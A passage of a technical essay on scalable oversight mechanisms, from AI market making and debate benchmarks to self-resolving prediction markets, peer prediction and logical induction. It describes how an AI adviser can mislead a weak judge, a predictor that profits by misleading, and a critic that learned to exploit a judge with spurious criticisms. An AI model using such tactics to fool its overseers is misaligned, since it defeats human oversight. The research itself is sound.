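Gho and colleagues report that medium-sized models gain the most, because small ones reason too poorly to benefit and large ones have less room to improve. The Qwen results roughly fit this pattern, with the average gain rising from almost nothing for the smallest model, at 0.6 billion parameters, to 14.0 points at 8 billion, then dropping to 4.0 at 32 billion and 6.5 at 235 billion. But among the Llama models, the largest gained the most and the 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy.

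A lack of room to improve can explain small gains but not losses. The trader's instructions might explain the losses. If the market maker is already certain of its answer, only an argument against that answer can move the quote, so the more often a model is right, the more often its trader argues against a correct answer. In the paper's sample prompt, the market maker is certain that it is morally acceptable to wash dishes with dishwashing liquid, and the trader has to shift that view as far as it can.

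Suppose the trader's arguments overturn 5% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy loses 3 points and gains 12, so it ends at 69%. A model that starts at 90% loses 4.5 points and gains 3, so it ends at 88.5%, even though the arguments are equally good in both cases. In Hubinger's design, training the predictor is meant to prevent this loss.

Gho and colleagues also claim that market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate. Their table lists only changes from the first judgment, and neither the text nor the appendices give debate scores. They mention that debate produced larger gains in some configurations. If debate still finished no higher in those configurations, it must have started from less accurate answers, and part of market making's lead existed before trading began.

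### Trading or just thinking again

The loop can't stop early until it has three quotes, so the market maker judges each question at least three times. The baseline is its first attempt. Some models may do better simply because they get to try again or can draw on the earlier text. The researchers could have tested this by asking the market maker to reconsider without a trader, or by taking a majority vote over the same number of independent answers, but they did neither.

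A theorem in *Debate or Vote* (2025) shows why this comparison is needed. If the other models' average belief equals a model's own, exchanging answers brings that model no closer to the truth on average, in any round. For example, suppose a model's belief is represented by an urn with three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so it gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. The model receives an answer from another copy, which is right with probability 0.6, and adds a ball for that answer. Its belief in the right answer rises to 4/6 with probability 0.6 and falls to 3/6 with probability 0.4, so the average is still 0.6.

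The urn model only counts answers. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), belief drifts towards the right answer if each model also states its confidence and more confident answers are more often correct. Gho and colleagues' trader gives a reason, which could help in a similar way if reasons for right answers tend to be more convincing. Their experiment can't separate this effect from the benefit of trying again.

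Newer work on debate shows how much such comparisons matter. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) used difficult science questions, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 advising a weaker judge. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, accuracy was 24.6% without advice, 60.9% when the judge saw each adviser's independent answer, and 63.9% after a debate, so most of the improvement did not require debate. With a smaller judge, Gemma-3-4B, the independent answers did slightly better than debate, by 52.2% to 50.0%. A protocol in which the advisers worked together to resolve their disagreement beat debate with both judges, at 67.5% and 65.9%.

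The stopping rule also adds some noise. Suppose the last three quotes are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.41. They lie within 0.2 of one another, so the loop stops and records "no", although the previous quote meant "yes". When quotes hover around 0.5, the recorded answer can therefore be right or wrong depending on when the loop stops. A stricter rule would require the last three quotes to fall on the same side of 0.5, with the number of questions that never settled reported separately.

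The experiment also didn't test whether Hubinger's scheme can withstand deception, as it must. The prompt told the trader to argue "without making up information", and Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith. The trader and the market maker were also the same model, so the results don't show how the scheme would work with a market maker less capable than the trader.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

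Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because a judge who believes whatever the model tells her can score very well without overseeing it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to defend on a sample of school maths problems, it chose the right one over 90% of the time.

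Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth. They run the protocol twice on each question. In the first run the model argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability t. In the second it argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability f. The difference in logarithmic scores is

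ln t − ln f,

which is 0.29 if t is 0.8 and f is 0.6. The experiments used a quadratic version to avoid infinite scores. It simplifies to 2(t − f), so it runs from −2, when only lies persuade the judge, to 2, when only the truth does.

They tried this on 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with calculators, as the advocates.

| Protocol | What the judge has to go on | Score |
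| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Arguments for both answers | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Naive judge | The question alone | 1.24 |
| "Propaganda" | One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | One advocate, whom the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate's advantage over no help is modest, partly because the judge could already do most of these problems. Consultancy's low score is more striking. When the judge could question the advocate, lying worked nearly as well as honesty. This is a reason not to rely on the judge's own questions, though in Hubinger's cross-examination a capable model asks the questions. The consultants also had a different prompt, which may explain some of the low score.

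Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues list market making among the protocols others have proposed, but they do not benchmark it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also mentions market making but tests only debate, consultancy and grading the answer alone.

The score doesn't carry over directly, because Hubinger's adversary has no side to defend, but it could apply to the predictor. A researcher would run the loop twice, opening with a quote of 0.9 for the true answer and then with 0.1, and compare the predictor's losses on the two opening quotes. If the judge ends at 0.8 both times, the loss is 0.54 for the truthful quote and 1.86 for the false one, so the predictor does better by being honest. But the adversary reads the quote and argues against it, so the opening quote may change what the judge hears. If she ends at 0.8 after the truthful quote but at 0.1 after the false one, the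 false quote's loss is 0.33, and the predictor does better by misleading her.

### An experiment that would test the proposal

The cheapest test would replace the human judge with a formula. In Shah's example, a judge sees ten of 100 coins and estimates how many of the 100 are heads, and a simple formula describes her answers. Researchers could use this formula to train a predictor and an adversary on Hubinger's losses, varying the number of heads among the 100 coins. With 60 heads, the predictor's first prediction should be 51 if the adversary learns to show coins at random, and 55 if it learns to show only heads. If training settles into the equilibrium that a myopic adversary should reach, the first prediction should be 50 regardless of the number of heads. The result would show which of these outcomes training favours, or whether it keeps cycling between them.

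A test with language models would need a separate judge who can't see something the models can, such as the passage a question is about. The researchers would know the right answers but keep them out of training, and the adversary would be free to lie. After training, the researchers would compare the predictor's first quote on new questions with the judge's final judgment. The original model would also forecast that judgment, as would a copy trained on verdicts the judge gave without hearing any arguments. If the predictor's forecasts weren't more accurate than both models' forecasts, the adversary would have contributed nothing.

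The researchers would then score the quotes of the predictor and its rivals against the right answers to see whether training with the adversary had made the predictor more or less accurate. They could also apply the martingale test to the predictor's quotes, as He and colleagues did with models debating their own clones.

Two experiments that trained debaters suggest taking these measurements throughout training, because a single measurement at the end could miss what happened in either one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge supplied the reward, and debate raised the answers' peak accuracy and prevented the decline that otherwise followed. The paper also describes a similar experiment on mathematics, in which answers improved but the critic learned to exploit a weaker judge with spurious criticisms.

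To check that a quote isn't stable only against the adversary the predictor was trained with, researchers could freeze the predictor, train a new adversary against it, and show the new arguments to the judge. If these arguments change her mind in a way the frozen predictor didn't predict, its first quote did not match the view she would hold after hearing every argument.

Using a model as the judge would save money but could distort the result. A weak model might keep a mistake that a person would correct, a difference that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports for debate. Researchers could train with an AI judge and reserve people for the final comparison, since the scheme needs only one verdict per transcript. If three people judged each of 500 questions and each verdict took ten minutes, the comparison would take 250 hours of their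 time.

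## Markets settled by their own later prices

The schemes so far rely on a judge when nobody can observe the answer. A self-resolving market instead settles its bets on later prices or reports in the same market, so it can run on questions that nobody will ever answer, such as who would have won an election if a foreign government had not interfered.

### Why any closing price can sustain itself

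In the simplest design, each "yes" share pays the market's closing price. A trader does best by moving the price to the settlement value she expects. If everyone expects the market to close at 0.9, each trader's best move is to take the price to 0.9, so it does close there. The same holds for 0.2 or any other price, even if all the traders know that the claim is false.

The economist John Maynard Keynes described this problem in 1936 by comparing the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a set of photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choices best match the average, so a reader who wants to win sets aside her own taste and guesses which faces the other readers will expect others to choose.

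A trader who knows when the market will close can profit regardless of the truth, because her own last trade sets the closing price. With b = 1 in Hanson's formula, she earns 0.37 by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.9 in the last second. The closing time therefore has to be random or secret.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. Suppose informed traders have brought the price to 0.8 and someone pushes it down to 0.2. If the market settles on the outcome, a trader who gives the claim a probability of 0.8 expects to earn 0.83 by moving the price back, so the manipulator is in effect paying others to correct him. If the market settles on its closing price, she earns the 0.83 only if the price is still 0.8 at the close. If she thinks the manipulator will push it back to 0.2 before the close, she expects to lose 0.83 by correcting it.

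Even a small chance of a real settlement removes the false equilibria in theory. Suppose all the traders give a claim a probability of 0.5, the price is 0.9, and the organiser has a 1% chance of learning the answer and settling on it. If the price stays at 0.9, the expected settlement value is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.896, so traders should sell. The only price that equals its own expected settlement value is 0.5. But the incentive to move towards it is tiny, because a trader who moves the price from 0.9 to 0.896 expects to earn less than 0.0001.

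*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a prediction market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the researchers paid the traders according to the final prices, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The survey points out that this is no evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders expected to be paid according to the replication results when they placed their bets.

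### An experiment with human traders

Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, argue that traders will usually bet on the question as written. Traders need to predict each other's bets, and the question itself is the only thing they can all be expected to notice, so a convention should arise of taking it at face value. The stock market is a partial precedent, because traders pay attention to a company's prospects even though no final event ever reveals the correct value of a share. But a share entitles its owner to part of the company's profits, whereas a bet that pays the closing price has no value apart from what other traders do. The 2024 survey calls a market in such bets a bubble for this reason.

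To test the idea, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams recruited six people to trade in ten rounds, each on the share of black balls in an imaginary urn. They randomly assigned three traders to a market that settled on the true share and three to a market that settled on its own closing price. All the traders knew which kind of market they were in. Once a minute, each trader received the result of a random draw from the urn. The market closed at a random moment 60 to 120 seconds after the fifth draw, and the traders didn't know this interval. Each began with £10 and could win more or lose it all.

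| Round | True share of black balls (%) | Closing price, settled on the true share (%) | Closing price, self-resolving (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| 2 | 81 | 86 | 95 |
| 3 | 22 | 28 | 10 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 2 |
| 6 | 39 | 24 | 30 |
| 7 | 66 | 88 | 75 |
| 8 | 75 | 80 | 70 |
| 9 | 28 | 72 | 24 |
| 10 | 90 | 93 | 98 |

The self-resolving prices clearly followed the contents of the urns. Their closing prices differed from those in the ordinary markets by an average of 13.6 percentage points, and had a lower mean squared error (0.012 against 0.033). Almost all of that advantage comes from round 9, when the ordinary market's price was badly wrong. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 for the self-resolving markets and 0.014 for the ordinary ones. The ordinary market was closer to the truth in six of the ten rounds.

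Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams present the study only as a demonstration that self-resolving markets can work, because twenty markets are too few to show that the two kinds behave alike in general. The instructions may also have helped the self-resolving markets work by telling traders that the closing price represented the market's judgment of the probability, which suggests taking the question at face value. Only four of the six traders interviewed two days later could clearly explain how the two kinds of market paid out. One of them said that the draws were the only information available, so the sensible strategy was to use them and assume that others were too.

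The main limitation is that the traders had no other signal to coordinate on, no stake in the answer and no manipulator among them. The researchers suspect that the convention might collapse at the slightest sign of manipulation, and they suggest testing this next.

### Settling on a better-informed report

Srinivasan and colleagues replace the closing price with the report of someone who has seen more evidence than the traders it pays. Their market works as follows:

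1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, has some private evidence, and reports a probability once.
2. After every report, the market ends with a fixed probability α. Nobody knows in advance which report will be the last.
3. When the market ends, the last k traders receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else receives a score that measures how much closer her report was to the final report than the report before hers.

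This score is Hanson's rule with b = 1, settled at the final report instead of a judge's final judgment. The paper calls it a cross-entropy market scoring rule.

The organiser chooses α and k. To score 20 traders on average with k = 10, the paper's formula sets α at 1/(20 + 10), or 1/30. The market then has a 29% chance of ending within ten reports, in which case everybody receives the flat fee regardless of score.

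A market can settle on its final report instead of the truth because of the martingale property, which says that a trader's current probability equals the expected value of her probability after she learns more. Suppose a trader reports her honest probability, p. The final trader can work out what she knew and add the evidence that came afterwards. To the earlier trader, the final report is her own probability after learning more, so its expected value is p. Her expected score is therefore the same as it would be if the market settled on the truth.

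Take three traders who each run a different test on a program. Each test gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and the market opens at a probability of 0.5 that the program is secure. The first test says "secure", so the first trader reports 0.8. The second test agrees, which takes the honest probability to 0.94 (odds of 16 to 1). The second trader thinks there is a 76.5% chance that the third test will also say "secure" and take the final report to 0.985. Otherwise it will fall back to 0.8. The average is

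0.765 × 0.985 + 0.235 × 0.8 = 0.94,

which is her own probability. If the third test agrees, she earns 0.14. If it disagrees, she loses 0.11, though she did nothing wrong. On average she earns 0.08.

### When a lie moves the settlement

This argument assumes the trader reports honestly. A false report changes what later traders believe, and so changes the later price that settles her bet.

Srinivasan and colleagues give an extreme example. The market opens at 0.5, and the first trader's evidence will take her either to 0.49 or, rarely, to 0.99. The second trader has almost no evidence of his own. Suppose the first trader's evidence takes her to 0.49. If she reports 0.49, he reports about the same and she earns roughly nothing. If she reports 0.99 instead, he believes her and reports about 0.99, and she earns 0.64.

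In the program example, a trader may be tempted to report the opposite of her test result. Suppose the price is at 0.8 and the second trader's test returns "secure". If she reports this honestly, she raises the price to 0.94. If she pretends the result was "flawed", she can lower it to 0.5, which is a bigger move and earns more if the final trader believes her. Later tests reduce the gain from lying because they will probably return "secure" and pull the final report back up. The table gives her expected score for each choice, depending on the price she finds and the number of tests after hers.

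| Price before her report | Honest report | Lie, no later test | Lie, one later test | Lie, two later tests | Lie, three later tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.081 | 0.223 | 0.003 | −0.101 | −0.181 |
| 0.94 | 0.024 | 0.115 | 0.047 | −0.006 | −0.039 |
| 0.985 | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

At a price of 0.8, one later test is enough to make honesty the better choice. If the later tests were right only 60% of the time, it would take eight.

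The last k traders receive a flat fee instead of being scored against the final report, because they report so close to the end that they could influence that report too much.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove a general limit on this influence. Let Δ be the gap between a trader's honest probability and the final report she expects after a lie. If the final trader has k pieces of evidence that the liar lacks, then

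|Δ| ≤ ¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)^k.

The number η is the smallest probability with which any piece of evidence can turn up, whether the claim is true or false. The overlap, 1 − δ, measures how similar the evidence a trader would see if the claim were true is to the evidence she would see if it were false. It is 1 for worthless evidence and 0 for evidence that settles the question. A test that is right 80% of the time has an overlap of 0.8, and one that is right 60% of the time has an overlap of 0.98. The limit contains the overlap raised to the power k, so it shrinks faster when the evidence is better. It falls below 0.01 after 21 later tests at 80% accuracy and after 149 at 60%. The limit covers the worst case, so fewer tests are often enough.

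The organiser could instead run two separate markets and settle each on a report from the other. A trader then can't influence her own settlement, but she has a reason to report a less extreme probability than she believes. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.94, and the report that settles her bet comes from a trader in the other market who has seen one test. She expects that report to be 0.66 on average, so 0.66 is her best report. More evidence in the other market again reduces the problem, but each market has only half the information.

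### The equilibrium claim and its assumptions

The 2023 version of the paper proves that honest reporting is an ε-perfect Bayesian equilibrium. This means that if everyone else reports honestly and believes the reports they see, no trader can raise her expected payment by more than ε by doing anything else. The organiser can make ε as small as she likes by increasing k.

A later revision makes a stronger claim, deriving a value of k above which honesty is strictly the best choice. It assumes that any two pieces of evidence a trader might receive differ in strength by at least some minimum amount. However, one step in the proof for the basic cross-entropy score also assumes that every probability stays between η and 1 − η. For 80% tests these limits are 0.2 and 0.8, but two agreeing tests already take the price to 0.94. In the table above, the number of later tests needed to deter the lie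 rises from one to two to three as the price approaches 1, so no fixed k makes honesty strictly best at every price. The liar's possible gain also shrinks, which is why the original version's weaker claim is safer. That version recommends choosing k for a range of prices that stops just short of 0 and 1.

Both results rest on five assumptions:

- Traders are rational and care only about their expected payment, and they all know this about each other.
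- They start from the same prior probabilities.
- Each possible piece of evidence leads to a different probability, so that others can work out from a report what the trader saw.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one trader's evidence says nothing about another's.
- Every trader's evidence carries at least some minimum amount of information.

Ordinary prediction markets need much the same assumptions for their own proofs of honesty, and Srinivasan and colleagues count only the last as new. But an ordinary market that violates them still settles on the truth, and a self-resolving one doesn't. Suppose the three testers had unknowingly run the same test. Three verdicts of "secure" would take the final report to 0.985 when the evidence supports only 0.8, and the market would pay all of them for agreeing. (AI traders built on the same model are an obvious case of this.)

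The last assumption is doubtful when gathering evidence takes money or effort, a case the paper leaves for future work. In the program example, a trader who arrives when the price is 0.5 expects to earn 0.19 by running her test. She expects 0.13 at a price of 0.8, 0.05 at 0.94, and 0.01 at 0.985. If running a test costs 0.06, nobody runs one once the price has reached 0.94. Later traders will then repeat the price, and the final report will contain no more evidence than the reports it is supposed to check. A trader who foresees this can lie as profitably as if there were no later tests. Raising the stakes b delays the problem, because the rewards grow while the cost of a test stays the same.

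The design is also of little use for questions on which later traders will know no more than earlier ones. It suits questions on which evidence gradually accumulates without ever becoming conclusive, such as whether a virus escaped from a laboratory. A trader early in the pandemic would have had a reason to predict what better-informed people would think years later, provided the market stayed open that long.

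### Other equilibria and manipulation

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, but there are others. If everyone expects every report to be 0.7, whatever the evidence, then 0.7 is each trader's best report. Srinivasan and colleagues can't rule out such uninformative equilibria, but their scoring makes them unattractive, because a trader who repeats the previous report earns zero, while an honest trader with useful evidence expects to earn more than zero.

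The first trader is an exception because she moves the probability away from the market's opening value. If the market opens at 0.5 and the convention is that everyone reports 0.99, she earns 0.64, but she would expect only 0.19 from honestly reporting the result of an 80% test. The trader with the most influence over which convention takes hold may therefore prefer an uninformative one.

Traders can reach a more lucrative equilibrium if the organiser pays them before the market ends by settling each report against the one k places later. If k is even, they can alternate between reports of 0.01 and 0.99. Each trader then moves the probability by 0.98, exactly matches the report that settles her bet, and earns 4.5. With reports of 0 and 1, the payment is infinite. Settling every report against the same final report prevents this, because the total of the scores then has the same fixed limit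 as in Hanson's market.

Finally, all the traders could swap the meanings of "true" and "false", so that a report of 0.8 means 0.2. The swap wouldn't show up in the scores, but according to the paper, traders are very unlikely to coordinate on it.

Someone who wants to distort the result, and doesn't mind losing money, has less power here than in the closing-price market, because he can report only once and doesn't know when the market will end. If 5 of 20 traders are manipulators, and all 20 are equally likely to report last, the chance that a manipulator makes the final report is 25%, assuming that no one can enter under several names. To limit this risk, the organiser can attract more honest traders, average several late reports, or have people she trusts report last. But a manipulator can distort the result even if he reports earlier, because honest traders take his report for evidence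 and build on it. Cancelling five false test results takes about as many honest ones.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* calls the name "self-resolving prediction market" a misnomer and classes the design as a sequential form of peer prediction, which pays people based on how their answers compare with other people's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005 for product reviews and similar feedback. Their system uses each report to forecast what another person will say and scores the forecast, rather than simply paying people for agreeing. Suppose two testers each run an 80% accurate test on a program that is equally likely to be secure or flawed. If one reports "secure", the system forecasts a probability of 0.68 that the other will say the same, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2.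 If she reports "flawed", the forecast that the other will say "secure" is 0.32. Under the logarithmic rule, a tester whose test said "secure" expects a score of −0.63 for reporting it and −0.90 for lying, provided the other tester is honest. However, if both always say "secure", each scores −0.39, which is better than either would expect from honesty. The organiser also has to know the prior probabilities and the accuracy of the tests to make the forecasts. The market of Srinivasan and colleagues improves on the first problem by paying nothing for mere repetition, and on the second by letting the traders update the probabilities themselves.

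Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the prior. Each person answers the question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, and the predictions earn a separate score for accuracy. This works because people who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do. Suppose a large group of testers runs 80% tests on a program that is secure. About 80% of them see "secure" and predict that 68% will say so, while the rest predict that 32% will. The average prediction (a geometric mean) is 58%, so "secure" is more common than expected and scores ln(0.80/0.58), or about 0.31. "Flawed" is less common than expected and scores about -0.62. A tester doesn't know which answer will be more common than predicted, but given the shared prior, her own result is her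 best guess. The method needs a large group of people who answer without seeing each other's answers, so unlike a market, it doesn't lead them to a joint estimate. If they all agree to give the same answer and predict that everyone will, each scores zero.

According to Srinivasan and colleagues, few experiments have tested methods of this kind, and the results are mixed. They depend on details such as whether an uninformative equilibrium was available and whether people made an effort. Srinivasan and colleagues call testing their own mechanism the most important next step.

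### Traders who exchange arguments

In all these designs people exchange only numbers or short answers. *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) gives an example in which numbers aren't enough. An event has three possible outcomes, x, y and z. Half of the experts know that y didn't happen, and the other half know that z didn't. Each expert therefore gives x a probability of one half, and the average is also one half, although together they know that x happened. Sophisticated traders might work this out from the way others trade, but telling each other what they know would be easier.

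The proposed market uses play money and gives traders a reason to publish their evidence. A trader who disagrees with the price buys or sells, then publishes the evidence behind her view. If the evidence persuades other traders, the price moves in her favour. When nobody else wants to join, a random generator settles the market, returning "true" with a probability equal to the final price. On average, this pays the same as settling at the final price. The market produces a probability and a set of published arguments that explain it.

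In the program example, a trader who knows about the 10,000 tests buys a share at 0.5 and publishes the results, which raises the price to 0.8. A second trader knows that none of the tests used outside input. He sells a share at 0.8 and publishes this fact, and the price falls to 0.3. If the market ends there, the second trader makes 0.5 per share on average and the first loses 0.2. Publishing only part of the evidence is therefore risky when somebody else knows the rest, as in the marginal value mechanism.

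Osipov and Osipov argue that trading on one's real opinion and then sharing the evidence is a natural equilibrium, and their argument doesn't require traders to update by the laws of probability. But in their model a trader can only publish everything she knows or stay silent, so it leaves out the trader who reveals a persuasive fact without its context. In a real market, a trader who knew both facts about the program could buy one share at 0.5, publish the test results, sell two shares at 0.8, and then publish the missing context. She would make 0.8 in total, the same as the combined rewards for these two arguments in Hubinger's scheme, and the other traders would pay for it.

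The model also assumes that traders ignore the possibility that others will arrive later, and that no single trader can shift the final price by trading alone. Under the second assumption, the manipulator in the closing-price market could not move the price through his own trades, but he could still move it by publishing false evidence. Since no outcome ever settles the bets, the other traders would have to notice that the evidence was false.

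## Markets on statements that may never be proved or refuted

The self-resolving markets in the previous section receive no outside answers. Markets on mathematical claims are a middle case, because some claims can be proved while others stay open forever.

An ordinary bet can handle some claims about an endless future. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, give two examples. A bet that Bob will die pays $1 when he dies. This claim is verifiable, because an observation will eventually confirm it if it is true. A bet that Bob is immortal pays $1 at once, and the holder has to give it back if Bob dies. That claim is falsifiable, because an observation will eventually refute it if it is false.

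The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Finding another pair doesn't prove it, and a long search that finds none doesn't refute it. A proof could settle it, but in any consistent system of axioms for arithmetic, some true statements have no proof.

### How logical induction values an open bet

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a market that prices every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The market is meant to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has worked them out. The ordinary laws of probability don't allow this. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from logic alone, so anyone who obeys those laws must be as sure of it as that 1 + 1 = 2.

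The market works as follows:

- A theorem prover publishes theorems over time. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.
- A market maker posts a price for every sentence each day. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- Traders, which are computer programs, look at all the prices so far and buy or sell at the day's prices.

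The prices meet the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. "Efficiently computable" means that the trader's running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, notes that this limit on running time isn't crucial. With a stricter limit, the prices would take less computation but would reflect fewer patterns.

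Measuring a trader's profit requires a value for her shares in sentences that have not yet been proved or refuted. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on a given day if it makes all the theorems published so far true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The criterion uses the combined value of a trader's cash and shares in each plausible world. She exploits the market if these values, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, have a lower limit but no upper limit.

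In one of the paper's examples, a trader buys ten shares in a sentence A at 20 cents each and ten in a sentence B at 30 cents each, spending $5. Peano arithmetic can prove neither A nor B, but it can prove "A or B".

| World | Net value of her position | Plausible once "A or B" has a proof? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both false | −$5 | No |
| Only A true | $5 | Yes |
| Only B true | $5 | Yes |
| Both true | $15 | Yes |

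After the proof appears, the trader is at least $5 ahead in every plausible world. If the prices stayed the same, she could repeat the trade every day and exploit the market.

If a statement is never proved or refuted, shares for or against it will never pay cash, so a person would have no reason to hold them except to resell them. Logical induction avoids this problem because its traders are part of a mathematical definition, which counts what their shares would be worth in plausible worlds as profit, even if the shares never pay out.

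### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

The market maker has to choose prices that take traders' orders into account, but those orders depend on the prices. Finding such a price may be impossible for a sentence such as "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents." A trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more wants to trade at every possible price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require orders to change continuously with prices, so a trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must do neither at some price in between.

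Their algorithm adds the orders of many traders together, as if a single "supertrader" had placed them, and includes more traders each day. It then looks for prices at which the supertrader trades almost nothing. Suppose one trader orders 6 − 10p shares at price p and another orders 3 − 10p. The total is 9 − 20p, which is zero at p = 0.45. At that price, the first trader buys 1.5 shares and the second sells 1.5. If the supertrader is still buying at a price of 1, the price can stay there, because nobody can profit by paying $1 for a share. With many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the algorithm gets close enough to them by trying one fraction after another.

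The algorithm also has to limit each trader's losses. In Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's version, every trader has a budget, the budgets add up to a finite amount, and the algorithm cancels any trades that a trader couldn't cover in some plausible world. If one trader made unlimited profits, the limited losses of the others couldn't offset them, so the supertrader would make unlimited profits too. But the supertrader hardly trades, so it can't make unlimited profits, and neither can any single trader.

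### Where the prices end up

Garrabrant and colleagues prove several results about every market that meets their criterion. The proofs mostly describe a trader who would exploit the market if the result were false.

Every price converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6 forever, a trader could buy at 0.4, sell at 0.6 and gain 0.2 on each swing.

The price of a provable sentence goes to 1. If it stayed at 0.9 after the proof appeared, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 0.1 each time. For the same reason, the price of a refutable sentence goes to 0.

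The limits form a coherent probability distribution, even over undecidable sentences, which the axioms can neither prove nor refute. For example, if the axioms imply that A and B can't both be true, the limit for "A or B" is the sum of the limits for A and B. If A provably implies B, the limit for B is at least as high as the limit for A.

The price of an undecidable sentence has a limit strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell towards 0, a trader with $1 could spend 50 cents on shares when it drops below 1/2, 25 cents when it drops below 1/4, and so on, getting at least one share each time. After ten purchases she has spent just under $1, and her shares are worth at least $10 in any world where the sentence is true. Such a world always remains plausible because the axioms can't refute the sentence. Her maximum possible wealth therefore grows without bound, while she never risks more than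 $1. The same argument applied to the sentence's negation shows that the price can't go to 1.

### What the limits leave undetermined

For an undecidable sentence, these results allow a wide range of prices. The paper gives a lower bound proportional to 2^(−k), where k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out the sentence. A sentence that takes ten more bits has a bound about a thousand times lower. The bound depends on the sentence's complexity, not on evidence for it. No theorem in the parts of the theory described here determines a single correct limit, so two markets that meet the criterion could presumably settle at 0.3 and 0.7 on the same undecidable sentence.

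The limit can also be below 1 for a sentence that mathematicians have good reason to believe. Kurt Gödel showed that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so the price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" has a limit below 1. But for any n, the price of "no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction" goes to 1, because a computer can check every proof up to that length.

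This gap illustrates Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's objection that logical induction doesn't connect a general claim to its cases as probability theory would. They also object that the market treats its axioms as given. They would like a market that provides a reason to trust a formal theory, ideally that traders who rely on the theory make money.

The guarantees concern only the long run. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, and the market would still meet the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor and call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

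Logical induction also has no way to evaluate claims about values. Suppose someone added "Liberal democracy is a good idea" to the language as a new symbol with no axioms about it. The theorem prover could never prove or refute the statement, so its price would settle strictly between 0 and 1, whether or not liberal democracy is a good idea.

### Betting on a game instead of a proof

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose bets that don't depend on a formal theory. They first rule out a simpler idea, revaluing each share every day by checking the claim on a growing range of numbers. This doesn't work for the twin prime conjecture, which is that every number n has a pair of twin primes above it. If day t's check covers only the numbers up to t, it has to include the case n = t, which requires a pair above t among numbers no larger than t. The check fails every day, so the share is always worth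 nothing, even if the conjecture is true.

A better rule might handle this example, but the paper proves that if the market includes claims with at least four alternating layers of "for every" and "there is", no computable rule can give every share a daily value that converges to 1 if its claim is true and to 0 if it is false.

Their alternative is a game between a verifier, who defends the claim, and a falsifier, who attacks it. They adapt it from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The falsifier chooses a number for each "for every", and the verifier chooses one for each "there is", in the order in which these phrases appear. For the twin prime conjecture, a game might go like this:

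1. The claim begins with "for every n", so the falsifier moves first. He names 1,000.
2. The remaining claim is that there is a pair of twin primes above 1,000, so the verifier moves next. She names 1,019 and 1,021.
3. A computer confirms that both numbers are prime and above 1,000, so the verifier wins $1.

Either player may name a finite list of options. The verifier has to answer every number on the falsifier's list, but only one option on her own list has to work.

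The price of a claim is what traders will pay to play as its verifier. At a price of 0.9, the verifier puts in 90 cents, the falsifier puts in 10 cents, and the winner takes the dollar. The holder of a share in a "there is" claim has the option to exchange it for any finite set of cases she chooses, while the holder of a share in a "for every" claim is obliged to accept the cases her opponent picks. A bet on the twin prime conjecture can therefore end after two moves, although no number of games settles the conjecture.

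The market sets each price so that equal numbers of shares go to verifiers and falsifiers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use the same buy-low, sell-high trader as before to argue that prices converge. Their main claim is that the price goes to 1 if some program can win as verifier against every opposing program, and to 0 if some program can always win as falsifier.

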